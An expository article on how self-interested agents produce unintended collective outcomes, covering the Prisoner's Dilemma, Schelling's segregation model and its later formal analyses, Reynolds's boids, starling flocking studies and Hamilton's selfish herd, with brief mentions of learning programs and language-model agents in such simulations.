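# How self-interested agents produce collective outcomes nobody chose

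## Agents, incentives and emergent outcomes

When many individuals each act for their own advantage, the group can end up in a state that none of them intended and some or all of them dislike. Drivers who each pick the quickest road fill it until it is slow. Fishing crews who each take a good catch can deplete the fish they all depend on. Economists and biologists have long studied such outcomes among people and animals. Computer scientists now also find them among programs, including those that set prices and language models that act on a user's behalf. The vocabulary for describing these outcomes comes mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

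### Agents, payoffs and self-interest

An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as an animal, a person, a program, or a language model with tools like a web browser. Its payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. Economists usually measure payoffs in money or satisfaction. Biologists call the payoff fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, and machine-learning researchers call it reward.

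Most agents see only a small part of the group they belong to. A local rule is a rule of behaviour that uses only nearby or private information, such as the positions of the closest birds in a flock or a shop's own sales figures.

An agent is self-interested if it considers only its own payoff when choosing, whatever happens to the group, or if selection has shaped it to behave that way. It doesn't need feelings or purposes to fit this definition. People do have purposes. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) insisted that people fleeing a burning building really are trying to get out, not just behaving as if they disliked fire. A gene has no purposes, but it can influence how an animal behaves, though strictly the animal is the agent. Suppose one variant of a gene makes a bird push harder for food, and the bird raises more chicks as a result. The chicks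 inherit the variant, and after enough generations most of the birds push. The variant spreads because it leaves more copies, even if the flock as a whole eats less well.

A program that learns to set a shop's prices need not want anything either. Its designer has it favour prices that have brought the shop more profit. The calculation leaves out the profits of competing shops, so the program behaves as a self-interested seller would. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce more text, can behave the same way when someone writes "maximise your own profit" in its instructions. Its effect on a market does not depend on whether it also has wants.

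### Order without a planner

The idea that a society can have an order nobody planned is much older than computers. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), Adam Ferguson described the institutions of nations as "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". His examples were property and rank. The first man to claim a field for himself and his heirs did not foresee that civil law would grow out of the claim, and the first to follow a leader did not foresee a permanent subordination that greedy men would use as cover for taking his possessions. Ferguson evidently did not think unplanned results were always good.

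Adam Smith gave the more hopeful version in *Wealth of Nations* (1776). An individual who directs his capital to the most valuable use "intends only his own gain", but an invisible hand leads him to serve the public, usually without knowing how much. Smith and other writers of the Scottish Enlightenment argued that unplanned systems often do better than deliberately designed ones. In *Tipping Points*, H. Peyton Young traces this argument from them to the Austrian economists Carl Menger and Friedrich Hayek. Young adds that by Schelling's day, most economists had moved on to highly rational agents and their equilibria, and had little interest in order that evolves.

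Schelling revived the question without the optimism. Daniel Klein (1997), in *Convention, Social Order, and the Two Coordinations*, identifies two themes in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. The first is that a large-scale pattern can emerge without a large-scale design, and the second is that the people who produced the pattern may find it unsatisfactory. In one of Schelling's examples, which appears in the University of Pennsylvania's *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, people send holiday cards to those they expect to receive cards from. Everybody hates the practice, but nobody can end it alone. Schelling (1971) concluded from his better-known model of segregated neighbourhoods that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results".

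Individuals easily overlook the feedback between their own choices and the conditions they respond to. As Schelling put it, "my reaction to the environment is part of the environment". A driver who leaves early to avoid the traffic adds to the early traffic. Other drivers respond to her and she responds to them, so the pattern they settle into may have little to do with what any of them wanted.

### Weak and strong emergence

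Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, uses "emergent" to mean "arising from the local interaction of agents". Defined slightly more fully, an emergent outcome is a group-wide pattern that arises from the agents' interaction and that no agent's rule or goal specifies. Philosophers have also used the word for a much bolder claim.

Strong emergence is the bolder claim that a whole has powers that its parts and their arrangement do not account for. In a 1925 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad held that nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of such a whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. In a later version by the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, the whole also acts directly on its parts, and this influence is more than the parts' combined activity.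 Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), granted that strong emergence is logically possible but found it "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same few papers on embryos and consciousness, by then about twenty-five years old, as evidence that science had a use for it.

Bedau's alternative, weak emergence, requires no new powers. It applies to systems of many parts in which a rule determines what each part does next, usually from the present state of nearby parts. Large-scale facts about such a system, such as whether it is growing, consist entirely of facts about its parts. A large-scale fact is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule, the starting position and any later outside disturbances, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step to see the result.

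Bedau illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. Some patterns are easy to work out by hand. A square block of four living cells, for example, never changes. But the R pentomino, a connected group of five living cells, spreads outward for hundreds of steps and throws off small travelling patterns called gliders. The only known way to tell whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and the stable remains fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

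On Bedau's account, even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through every step of the simulation, though it would do so faster than a person. Conway proved that patterns in Life can be arranged to carry out any computation, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle. Repeated runs can still reveal regularities. Someone can run Life from many random starting positions, count how often a glider soon appears, and state the result as a small statistical law. Much research on groups of agents works this way.

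For most systems, including the R pentomino, nobody has proved that simulation is necessary, and Bedau relies on the fact that no shortcut has been found. Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that a definition requiring only the need for simulation is too weak. She also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, which means roughly that a description much shorter than a full list of the parts can capture them. That seems right for the outcomes that matter here. For example, "The town has split into two halves" is informative because it replaces a list of every household.

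Flocks, market prices and segregated towns are weakly emergent at most, since they consist only of what the agents do. They vary a good deal in how hard they are to derive. Schelling's neighbourhood model takes only a couple of paragraphs to describe, but VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* notes that its properties are extremely difficult to deduce analytically. Other unintended outcomes, most famously that of the Prisoner's Dilemma, take a few lines of arithmetic to derive, so by Bedau's strict test they are not emergent at all.

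### A stable outcome that is bad for everyone

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Silence counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confession as defecting. Researchers commonly replace the sentences with points, and the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives the usual values. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

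| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in either case, and Column faces the same payoffs. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

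A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, whereas mutual cooperation is not, since a player who switches to defection rises from 3 to 5. The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total payoff for the group. The totals in the table are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. The only equilibrium is therefore the worst outcome for the pair, and both players would trade it for the optimum if they could bind each other to cooperate. Schelling warned against hearing "equilibrium" as praise, pointing out that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging.

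The argument for defecting depends only on the order of the payoffs. The temptation to defect alone (5) must exceed the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which must exceed the punishment for mutual defection (1), which must exceed the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). The social optimum also depends on how large the payoffs are. If the temptation were 7, one player exploiting the other would yield a total of 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. To rule this out, the reward must be at least the average of the temptation and the lone cooperator's payoff, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

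Unselfish people can also fall into the trap if their goals differ, because payoffs can represent any goal. Two relief agencies, each trying to feed its own region, can bid up the price of the same grain until both feed fewer people.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. It can involve any number of agents. Economists often study it through the public goods game. Suppose ten players each have 10 coins, which they may put into a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with 30 coins. But a player who contributes 10 coins gets back only 3 from his own contribution, so a lone defector ends with 37 while the nine contributors get 27 each. If everyone reasons like the defector, nobody contributes and everyone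 ends with the original 10.

Markets have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. Both would gain from a swap, but each would gain more by getting the other's cap and keeping their own, so neither hands over a cap unless the exchange can be enforced. The benefits Smith attributed to the invisible hand therefore seem to depend on contracts, or at least reputations.

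People do not always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians at the Rand Corporation who devised the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the pair did not defect throughout. Flood and Dresher took the result as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash replied that a hundred rounds are a different game from one round. He pointed out that if play has no fixed end, cooperating until the other player defects, and defecting from then on, can be an equilibrium. Repetition can thus make cooperation stable among players who care only for themselves.

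### Where an agent's behaviour comes from

The definition of an equilibrium does not specify how agents reach one, or whether they do. Both depend partly on how the agents acquire their behaviour.

Some agents follow a fixed rule, like the one Conway wrote for the cells in the Game of Life. The rule stays the same however badly things turn out for the agent, so any change in the group comes from the agents' positions and circumstances.

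In other cases the behaviour comes from selection over generations. Bedau describes a model by the physicist Norman Packard in which simulated creatures search a grid for food. Genes determine how each creature moves in response to what it senses nearby. Creatures that find enough food survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit the genes with occasional random mutations, so better foraging spreads although no creature learns. The creatures also eat one another's food and get in one another's way, so what counts as good foraging shifts as the population changes. When Bedau and a colleague let the mutation rate itself evolve, it tended to fall to roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, although no creature had the population's capacity to adapt as its goal. In earlier runs with fixed rates, the fittest populations had appeared near that range.

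Reinforcement learning works within a single agent's lifetime. It is learning by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more frequent. In a very simple version, the program keeps an estimate *Q* of the reward that each action brings. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random. After receiving a reward *r*, it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

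*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and the current estimate is 2, a reward of 5 raises the estimate to 2.3. Fuller versions keep separate estimates for each situation the agent can recognise and count later rewards as well as immediate ones, usually at a discount.

Two such programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma are independent learners, which means that they learn at the same time and each treats the other as part of its environment. Defection has a higher average payoff against a partner whose behaviour is fixed, so both programs tend to estimate a higher value for it and drift towards mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. This outcome is not certain, because a partner that is still learning changes its behaviour, and a program that remembers earlier rounds can learn to make its cooperation depend on them.

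A language-model agent is a large language model that has a goal and acts repeatedly, by text or through tools. Its general abilities come from training, which often includes reinforcement learning, but its goal in a given task usually comes from a prompt. For a model that runs a shop, the prompt is text that might include its role, what it can observe and an instruction to earn as much as possible. The model writes an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next action. Two copies of one model can become rivals if their prompts put them in charge of different shops. Training also leaves habits that are not in the prompt, such as a tendency to be fair or to agree with others, so a model instructed to pursue only its own profit may not do so consistently.

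## Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods

Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could result from people choosing their homes one at a time, with nobody organising the outcome. He studied this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) by moving two kinds of counter around a board by hand. He was mainly concerned with the separation of black and white residents in American cities, but the model applies to any two groups whose members can recognise each other.

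### The rule

Each square of a grid is either empty or occupied by an agent from one of two groups. Schelling used 13 rows and 16 columns, placed the agents at random and left about a third of the squares empty. An agent's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares. The agent is content if its own group makes up at least a required share of those neighbours. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where the share would be high enough. Agents take turns until nobody wants to move. They do not try to predict one another's moves, and they have no objection to living entirely among their own group.

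A line of ten cells is enough to illustrate the rule. Suppose an agent's neighbours are the occupants of the two cells on either side, and each agent wants at least half of its neighbours to be like itself.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | A | A | – | B | B | – | A | B | B | B |
| **After one move** | A | A | A | B | B | – | – | B | B | B |
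| **After two moves** | A | A | A | – | B | B | – | B | B | B |

At the start, only the A in cell 7 is discontented, because all three of its neighbours are Bs. Cell 6 would be no better, so the A moves to cell 3, where two of its four neighbours are As. The B in cell 4 was content with one A and one B nearby, but now it has two As and one B, so it moves to cell 6, where both neighbours are Bs. Everyone is then content. Across all eight agents, the share of neighbours who are alike has risen from 10 in 18 (56%) to 16 in 18 (89%), although no agent required more than half.

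The A gained by moving but made the B worse off, and that harm played no part in the A's decision. Economists call such a side effect an externality. Every move in the model can have two, because it changes the mix both in the place the mover leaves and in the place it joins.

### What mild demands produce

Schelling varied the required share and the sizes of the groups. He measured the result by the average share of like neighbours.

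| Groups | Required share | Like neighbours at the start | Like neighbours at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in size | About one third | About 50% | Under 60% |
| One twice the size of the other | About 35% | 33% (minority), 67% (majority) | 67% (minority), 80% (majority) |
| Equal in size | One half | 53% and 46% | 83% and 80% |

In Schelling's runs with equal groups, agents who demanded that a third of their neighbours be of their own group produced only slight segregation, although summaries of the model often say that this demand is enough to segregate a city. Segregation rose sharply as the demand increased from about 35% to 50%. A higher demand makes more agents discontented at the outset, makes each mover settle among more of its own group, and makes each move more likely to dislodge someone else, and these effects compound. When both groups demanded half, the proportion of agents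 with no neighbours from the other group rose from about 10% to about 40%, or to two thirds when the same agents moved in a different order.

Schelling thought his samples were too small to generalise from seriously, but later computer runs have confirmed the main result. He also found that agents' motives are hard to infer from the final pattern. In one run, each agent wanted three like neighbours in the eight surrounding squares and did not care who occupied the rest. The board ended up with just over 75% like neighbours, about as segregated as if every agent had refused to be outnumbered.

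### Agents who prefer a mixed neighbourhood

Schelling's agents are as happy in a segregated area as in a mixed one, so their drift into segregation is perhaps unsurprising. In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2007) gave agents a reason to resist segregation by making them like an even mix best. An agent's satisfaction falls gradually as its own group grows beyond half of its neighbours, and drops to its minimum as soon as the agent is in a minority.

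The working-paper version, Pancs and Vriend (2003), gives figures for a board of 25 squares with ten agents of each kind. In random arrangements, an average of 47% of an agent's neighbours were of its own kind. After 100,000 turns, the figure was 80% for agents with Schelling's preferences and 73% for agents who preferred an even mix. Even with agents who preferred an even mix, 98% of runs ended in complete segregation.

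An agent of this kind will take an evenly mixed spot if it finds one. As the groups separate, such spots become scarce, and agents mostly have to choose between a large majority and a small minority, so they choose the majority. Pancs and Vriend confirmed that this bias caused the segregation by removing it, so that being outnumbered was no worse than outnumbering others by the same margin. The average share of like neighbours was then only 50%.

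On a ring, where a mover squeezes in between two others, segregation arises even when agents want an even mix and have no bias towards their own group. They crowd towards the border between the groups, and each arrival pushes earlier ones back into their own group's territory. Pancs and Vriend proved that complete segregation is the only long-run outcome. With ten agents of each kind, only four of the twenty end up with the even mix they all want.

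This trap differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the only Nash equilibrium is bad for both players. On the ring, when agents strictly prefer an even mix, every agent has one in every equilibrium. The agents do not stay in equilibrium, because each can always find another spot that is equally good, and such a move can spoil the mix for others.

### Why random moves drift towards segregation

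Simulations show what usually happens from the starting points researchers have tried. To get a general result, Peyton Young used a branch of game theory that deals with agents who occasionally make mistakes. He showed in 1998 that segregation tends to appear in the long run on a simple ring. Zhang proved a similar result for a full grid whose edges wrap round in *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (2011).

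In Zhang's version every house has an occupant, and at each turn chance picks two agents who may swap. An agent's utility, or satisfaction, is 1 with four like neighbours out of eight, 0.6 with eight and 0 with none, and it changes in a straight line between those points. If a swap would change the pair's combined utility by Δ*U*, they make it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ*U*))

The number β measures how reliably agents follow their preferences. When β is large, two agents seldom swap homes if the swap would lower their combined utility. One of them may still lose if the other gains more. Zhang assumes that the winner can compensate the loser, but the neighbours receive no compensation.

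Suppose the city starts as a perfect checkerboard, so that everyone has the ideal four like neighbours. A black agent and a white agent can swap homes without losing utility, but the swap leaves some of their former neighbours with only three like neighbours. If two of those neighbours, a black one and a white one who live apart, then swap homes, each ends up with five like neighbours and their combined utility rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Around the two homes, the number of neighbouring pairs of different colours falls from ten to six. With β at 10, the value in Zhang's simulations, the two agents are about twenty times as likely to make this swap as to reverse it.

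Zhang proved that the link between the two changes is exact. Write ρ for the number of mixed pairs in the whole city and *M* for the utility of having only like neighbours (0.6 here). Any swap between a black and a white agent from different neighbourhoods changes ρ by −(8/*M*)Δ*U*. Whatever benefits the swappers therefore reduces the contact between the groups. In the long run, the probability of finding the city in pattern *x*, relative to pattern *y*, is

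e^((β*M*/8)(ρ(*y*) − ρ(*x*)))

Patterns with fewer mixed pairs are more probable, and complete segregation has the fewest. If mistakes are rare enough, the city is completely segregated almost all the time.

The formula does not include the utility of an even mix, so the result is the same however much the agents value one, provided they would rather have all like neighbours than none. Once the city has divided, mixed streets exist only along the border. Elsewhere, an agent who moves alone to the other side sees its utility fall from 0.6 to 0, and the city can return to integration only if many agents in a row accept such a loss.

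Segregation need not be bad for the agents, though. In an earlier model, white agents slightly prefer white neighbours and black agents are indifferent to colour (Zhang, 2004, *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation*). White agents bid up prices in white areas, black agents have no reason to pay the premium, and the city becomes segregated. Under those assumptions, segregation maximises total utility. Zhang warns that any conclusion about welfare depends on the preferences the modeller assumes.

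### A sufficient cause and the actual cause

Some writers object that American cities did not become segregated this way. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a fellow blogger's complaint that segregation was "actively enforced and collectively sustained", not a by-product of innocuous choices. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of American segregation.

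Schelling acknowledged that his model left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and that individual choice might be the least important of the three causes of segregation. Zhang likewise did not expect his 2004 result to hold for the early twentieth century, when white residents used discriminatory prices, restrictive covenants and more hostile actions to keep black families out.

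Income seems to explain less of the segregation than one might expect, since studies cited in Zhang's 2011 article found high levels of it within every socioeconomic group. The article also describes a gap between preferences and outcomes that Schelling's mechanism could explain. In a 1982 national survey, 62% of black respondents chose "half black, half white" as their preferred neighbourhood. Yet in Chicago, Cleveland and Detroit, only about 3% of black residents lived in areas that were 40% to 60% black, according to the 1990 census. Discrimination or white reluctance could also produce that gap. In a survey from the 1990s, 45% of white respondents were willing to move into a neighbourhood that was one-third black.

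Social scientists have also objected to treating residents too much like particles. After two researchers showed in 2006 that the model has a physical analogue, Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, replied that the analogy does not address the underlying social dynamics. They pointed out that social science already had both a formal basis for explaining how residential choice produces segregation and simulations of the process.

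The best defence of the model is that it identifies a sufficient cause of segregation. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), it shows that preferences alone could segregate a city, not that they did so in any real one. That is still useful to know, because segregation may persist for a different reason than the one that created it. Schelling suspected that it might survive even if the economic differences that started it disappeared completely. In Zhang's 2011 model, it persists even though there is no discrimination, incomes are equal and everyone prefers an even mix. If real cities resemble the model, fair-housing laws are necessary but may not be enough to end segregation.

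Researchers can partly test whether real neighbourhoods resemble the grid model. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, compared it with the tipping model, also from Schelling's 1971 article. In the tipping model, residents care only about the mix inside one neighbourhood with fixed boundaries, and some tolerate less than others. A few newcomers from another group drive out the least tolerant residents, more newcomers take their homes, and the next least tolerant leave, until the newcomers' group has replaced the original residents. On the grid, people respond to whoever lives nearby, so each group should form large clusters and most change should happen at their edges.

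Census data from 1970 to 2000 for more than 100 US metropolitan areas matched the grid model on both points. Tipping mattered less than earlier work had suggested. In 1970s Chicago, for example, earlier studies found that white population growth dropped by about 30 percentage points once a district's minority share passed 5.7%. Davis and colleagues found that such estimates combined white departures from the city with white arrivals in distant suburbs. In urban districts far from existing minority clusters, they found no significant tipping in the first two decades and a small effect in the third. Close to the clusters, the effect averaged only about 5%. But both models assume that residents sort themselves by preference, so the comparison does not measure how much of the segregation was caused by preferences. Davis and colleagues attribute the rise in segregation to collective action and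 government intervention as well as white flight.

### Language models as residents

Some researchers have begun to replace the fixed rule with a language model that decides whether to move. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) keeps the standard grid and adds language-model abilities to the agents, so the effect of the change is easier to isolate. *SocioVerse2* (2026) simulates Chicago with 19,235 weighted agents representing about 2.65 million residents, using 241 household types that differ in race, income, family and neighbourhood. Each household decides whether to stay or move to a named district, rates its satisfaction and gives its reasons in words. Unlike Schelling's counters, the households can weigh schools, safety, transport, rent and social ties.

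In Schelling's model, very different motives can produce the same map, and the language models' written reasons could help distinguish between those motives. But the reasons are evidence about the language models, and a real family in Chicago might reason differently. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), which put several language models through a migration game adapted from Schelling's, proposes running the same experiment with people to find out which language model's choices are closest to theirs.

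## Flocking by rule and flocking out of self-interest

Each starling in a flock responds only to what it sees around it, yet the flock can turn so smoothly that it seems to have a leader. Households in Schelling's model also respond only to their neighbours, but a starling's neighbours never stop moving. A computer can reproduce this motion with a few simple rules. It is harder to explain why a self-interested animal would follow such rules, and most proposed answers involve predators.

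### Three rules for a simulated bird

In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) wanted to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path, which would have been tedious and error-prone. He programmed a single bird, made many copies and let them interact. Each copy, which he called a boid, follows three rules. It steers away from neighbours that are too close (separation), matches the speed and direction of nearby boids (alignment), and moves towards their average position (cohesion).

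Each rule produces a vector, a quantity with a size and a direction. Write *p*ᵢ for the position of boid *i* and *v*ᵢ for its velocity, and let *j* stand for any neighbour it can see. In a simple version of the model, the vectors are:

separation: *s*ᵢ = sum of (*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) over the neighbours that are too close

alignment: *a*ᵢ = (average of *v*ⱼ) − *v*ᵢ

cohesion: *c*ᵢ = (average of *p*ⱼ) − *p*ᵢ

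The boid adds a weighted sum of the three to its velocity and then moves. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, the update is:

*v*ᵢ ← *v*ᵢ + 0.2*s*ᵢ + 0.2*a*ᵢ + 0.1*c*ᵢ

*p*ᵢ ← *p*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ

Suppose birds A and B are flying north side by side, 2 metres apart, and C is 6 metres behind them, flying east. All three can see one another, but only birds within 3 metres of each other count as too close. Each pair of numbers below gives metres east, then metres north.

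| Bird | Position | Velocity | Separation | Alignment | Cohesion | New velocity | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −3) | (−0.15, 0.6) | (−0.15, 0.6) |
| **B** | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −3) | (0.35, 0.6) | (2.35, 0.6) |
| **C** | (1, −6) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 6) | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.8, −5.2) |

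For A, the separation vector is 2 metres long and points west, directly away from B. The average velocity of B and C is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting A's own velocity gives an alignment vector of (0.5, −0.5). Their average position is (1.5, −3), which is also A's cohesion vector because A is at (0, 0). The weighted sum of the three vectors is (−0.15, −0.4), so A slows down and veers slightly west. After one step, A and B are 2.5 metres apart instead of 2, and C has turned from east to north-east and moved a little closer to them. Repeated updates can turn scattered boids into a flock, although none of the three rules refers to a flock.

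Reynolds found that a weighted sum of the rules' outputs worked well in ordinary flight but could fail in an emergency. If one rule called for a left turn and another for a right turn, the two cancelled out and the boid flew straight into an obstacle. He therefore limited each boid's acceleration per step and allocated it first to the most urgent rule, collision avoidance.

He also found that each boid had to respond only to those nearby for the flock's motion to look natural. In an early version, every boid headed for the centre of the whole flock, so a widely scattered flock converged on one point all at once. Responding only to nearby boids also let a flock split to pass an obstacle, because no boid needed to stay with the whole group.

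### How many neighbours a starling responds to

A boid's neighbours are the other boids within a fixed distance, but starlings seem to respond to a fixed number of neighbours, however far away those are. For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings above their roost at Rome's main railway station in the winter of 2005–06. They used cameras 25 metres apart to work out the three-dimensional positions of most of the birds in ten flocks, the largest of which had about 2,600 members.

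Ballerini and colleagues had to infer which neighbours each starling was watching from photographs that showed only the birds' positions. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly in front or behind. This pattern gets weaker for the second- and third-nearest neighbours and disappears at about the sixth or seventh. Beyond that point, neighbours are as likely to be in one direction as another, which suggests that the bird is not responding to them.

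The average gap between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. This variation made it possible to tell whether starlings respond to a fixed number of neighbours or to every bird within a fixed distance. The number of neighbours a bird responded to showed no relation to density, while the distance in metres over which it responded grew with the gaps between birds. If starlings responded to every bird within a fixed distance, a bird in the densest flock might respond to ten others and a bird in the sparsest to only one.

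Responding to a fixed number of neighbours helps a flock stay together when a falcon attacks and the flock stretches. Birds that respond only to neighbours within a fixed distance lose contact once the gaps exceed that distance. Ballerini and colleagues simulated an attack on 200 birds and found that flocks using a fixed distance most often broke into five pieces, many of them single birds, while flocks in which each bird followed its three nearest neighbours most often stayed whole.

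The figure of six or seven is less certain than the general finding. The ten flocks came from some 500 recorded events, and the researchers had to leave out very dense flocks because their software could not match the birds between photographs. Other rules also fit the data. *Evolution of Collective Behaviour in an Artificial World* (Demšar and Lebar Bajec, 2017) describes a successful model with no fixed number of neighbours, in which a bird is less likely to respond to another the farther away it is. In another, each bird follows its seven closest neighbours but avoids only the closest one.

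Reynolds's model shows how a flock holds together, but not why a bird would join one. Boids have no payoffs, so a boid in a flock is no better off than one on its own. It follows the three rules only because Reynolds programmed it to. He compared joining a flock to seeking out "a nasty traffic jam", and suggested that birds evolved to do it because flocks offer protection from predators, a wider search for food, and opportunities to mate.

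### Hamilton's selfish herd

In *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971), the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why animals might group together without assuming that the group benefits. He imagined frogs sitting around the edge of a pond. A snake surfaces at a random place in the pond and seizes the nearest frog. A frog's domain of danger is the set of places closer to it than to any other frog. Along the pond's edge, this domain extends halfway to the next frog on each side.

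Suppose the edge is 12 metres long and four frogs, A to D, sit 3 metres apart, at 0, 3, 6 and 9 metres. Each has a domain of 3 metres and so a one-in-four chance of being the victim. Frog A then jumps from 0 to the middle of the gap between B and C. Frog D, now the most exposed, jumps between A and B.

| Frog | Domain at the start | After A jumps to 4.5 | After D jumps to 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
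| **A** | 3 m | 1.5 m | 1.125 m |
| **B** | 3 m | 3.75 m | 4.875 m |
| **C** | 3 m | 2.25 m | 5.25 m |
| **D** | 3 m | 4.5 m | 0.75 m |

By jumping, A halves its own risk from 25% to 12.5% and raises D's to 37.5%. D then jumps and cuts its risk to about 6%, mostly at the expense of C. The domains always add up to 12 metres and the snake always takes one frog, so jumping only moves the danger on to others, much as a mover in Schelling's model can make the neighbourhood worse for those who stay. B and C now have the most reason to jump, and if the frogs keep jumping they end up in a heap, where their average risk is still 25%. If a heap is easier for the snake to find than scattered frogs, they have all made themselves worse off.

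In open country a domain of danger is an area, which makes the geometry more complicated. Yang and Schmickl (2019), in *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds*, note that animals form only small clumps if they merely approach their nearest neighbour, as in Hamilton's original rule. They add that earlier models usually let animals pass through one another. In a real herd, the safe places in the middle fill up and latecomers cannot get in.

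Yang and Schmickl simulated 200 animals on a grid in which no two could occupy the same square. Each had a small neural network that chose its moves from information about the adjacent squares. After 2,000 moves, the 5% of animals with the fewest neighbours on average died, and offspring of the survivors replaced them. The simulation had no predator, and having few neighbours stood in for the risk of an attack. An animal's success therefore depended only on having more neighbours than others.

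In 500 runs of 3,000 generations, the herds passed through similar stages. By about the 80th generation, the animals stayed beside any neighbour they found, which produced many small groups. By the 200th, they left small groups for larger ones and formed big, stationary herds in which the inner animals had seven or eight neighbours. But animals on the edge were still the most likely to die, and those that kept moving did better than those that stayed. As they left, they exposed the animals behind them, which then moved too. By the 1,000th generation, long, drifting herds in which most animals had only about two neighbours had replaced the stationary ones.

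The whole population had lost cover because each animal was trying to get more of it. Yang and Schmickl confirmed that crowding was the cause by letting animals on the edge push their way in. When at least half of these attempts succeeded, the herds stayed compact and stationary.

### What evolves under different predators

Hamilton's snake always takes the nearest frog. In *A Balanced Mixture of Antagonistic Pressures Promotes the Evolution of Parallel Movement*, Demšar, Štrumbelj and Lebar Bajec (2016) tested how much the predator's hunting method affects the way prey evolve to move. Each simulated prey animal inherited its own rules of movement, and those that stayed alive and avoided collisions were more likely to breed, so selection acted on individuals. Eight predators hunted them, using one or two of four methods.

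When the predators attacked the nearest animal or the one at the edge of a group, the prey evolved to crowd together. When they attacked the most central animal or plunged into the densest area, as some whales do, the prey evolved to spread out. On a scale from 0 to 1, average density stayed above 0.75 in the first case and below 0.125 in the second. Crowded prey usually moved in circles. Parallel movement, which most people picture when they think of a flock, was most common when the prey faced a mix of both kinds of predator and neither kind dominated. The researchers measured this after removing the predators, so the prey were not simply fleeing in the same direction.

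Predators may also find it hard to single out one animal among many that look alike. Demšar and colleagues cite simulations by Kunz and colleagues in 2006 and Olson and colleagues in 2013 in which this confusion was enough for grouping to evolve. But Olson's team had assumed that a predator's attacks succeed less often when it can see more prey, which gives crowded prey an advantage. Confusion does not seem to be necessary, because when Demšar and Lebar Bajec made their predators impossible to confuse, the prey still evolved loose swarms, circling groups and parallel movement.

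Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, tried to avoid building in any advantage for groups. When a predator caught a prey animal, the predator gained a point and the prey lost one. Both received a small penalty for moving. Three predators and ten prey trained together by reinforcement learning. Over 2,000 rounds, the average distance between a prey animal and its nearest neighbour fell from 22% to about 19% of the greatest distance possible. The prey's alignment rose from 0.65, roughly what random directions would give, to 0.82 out of 1.

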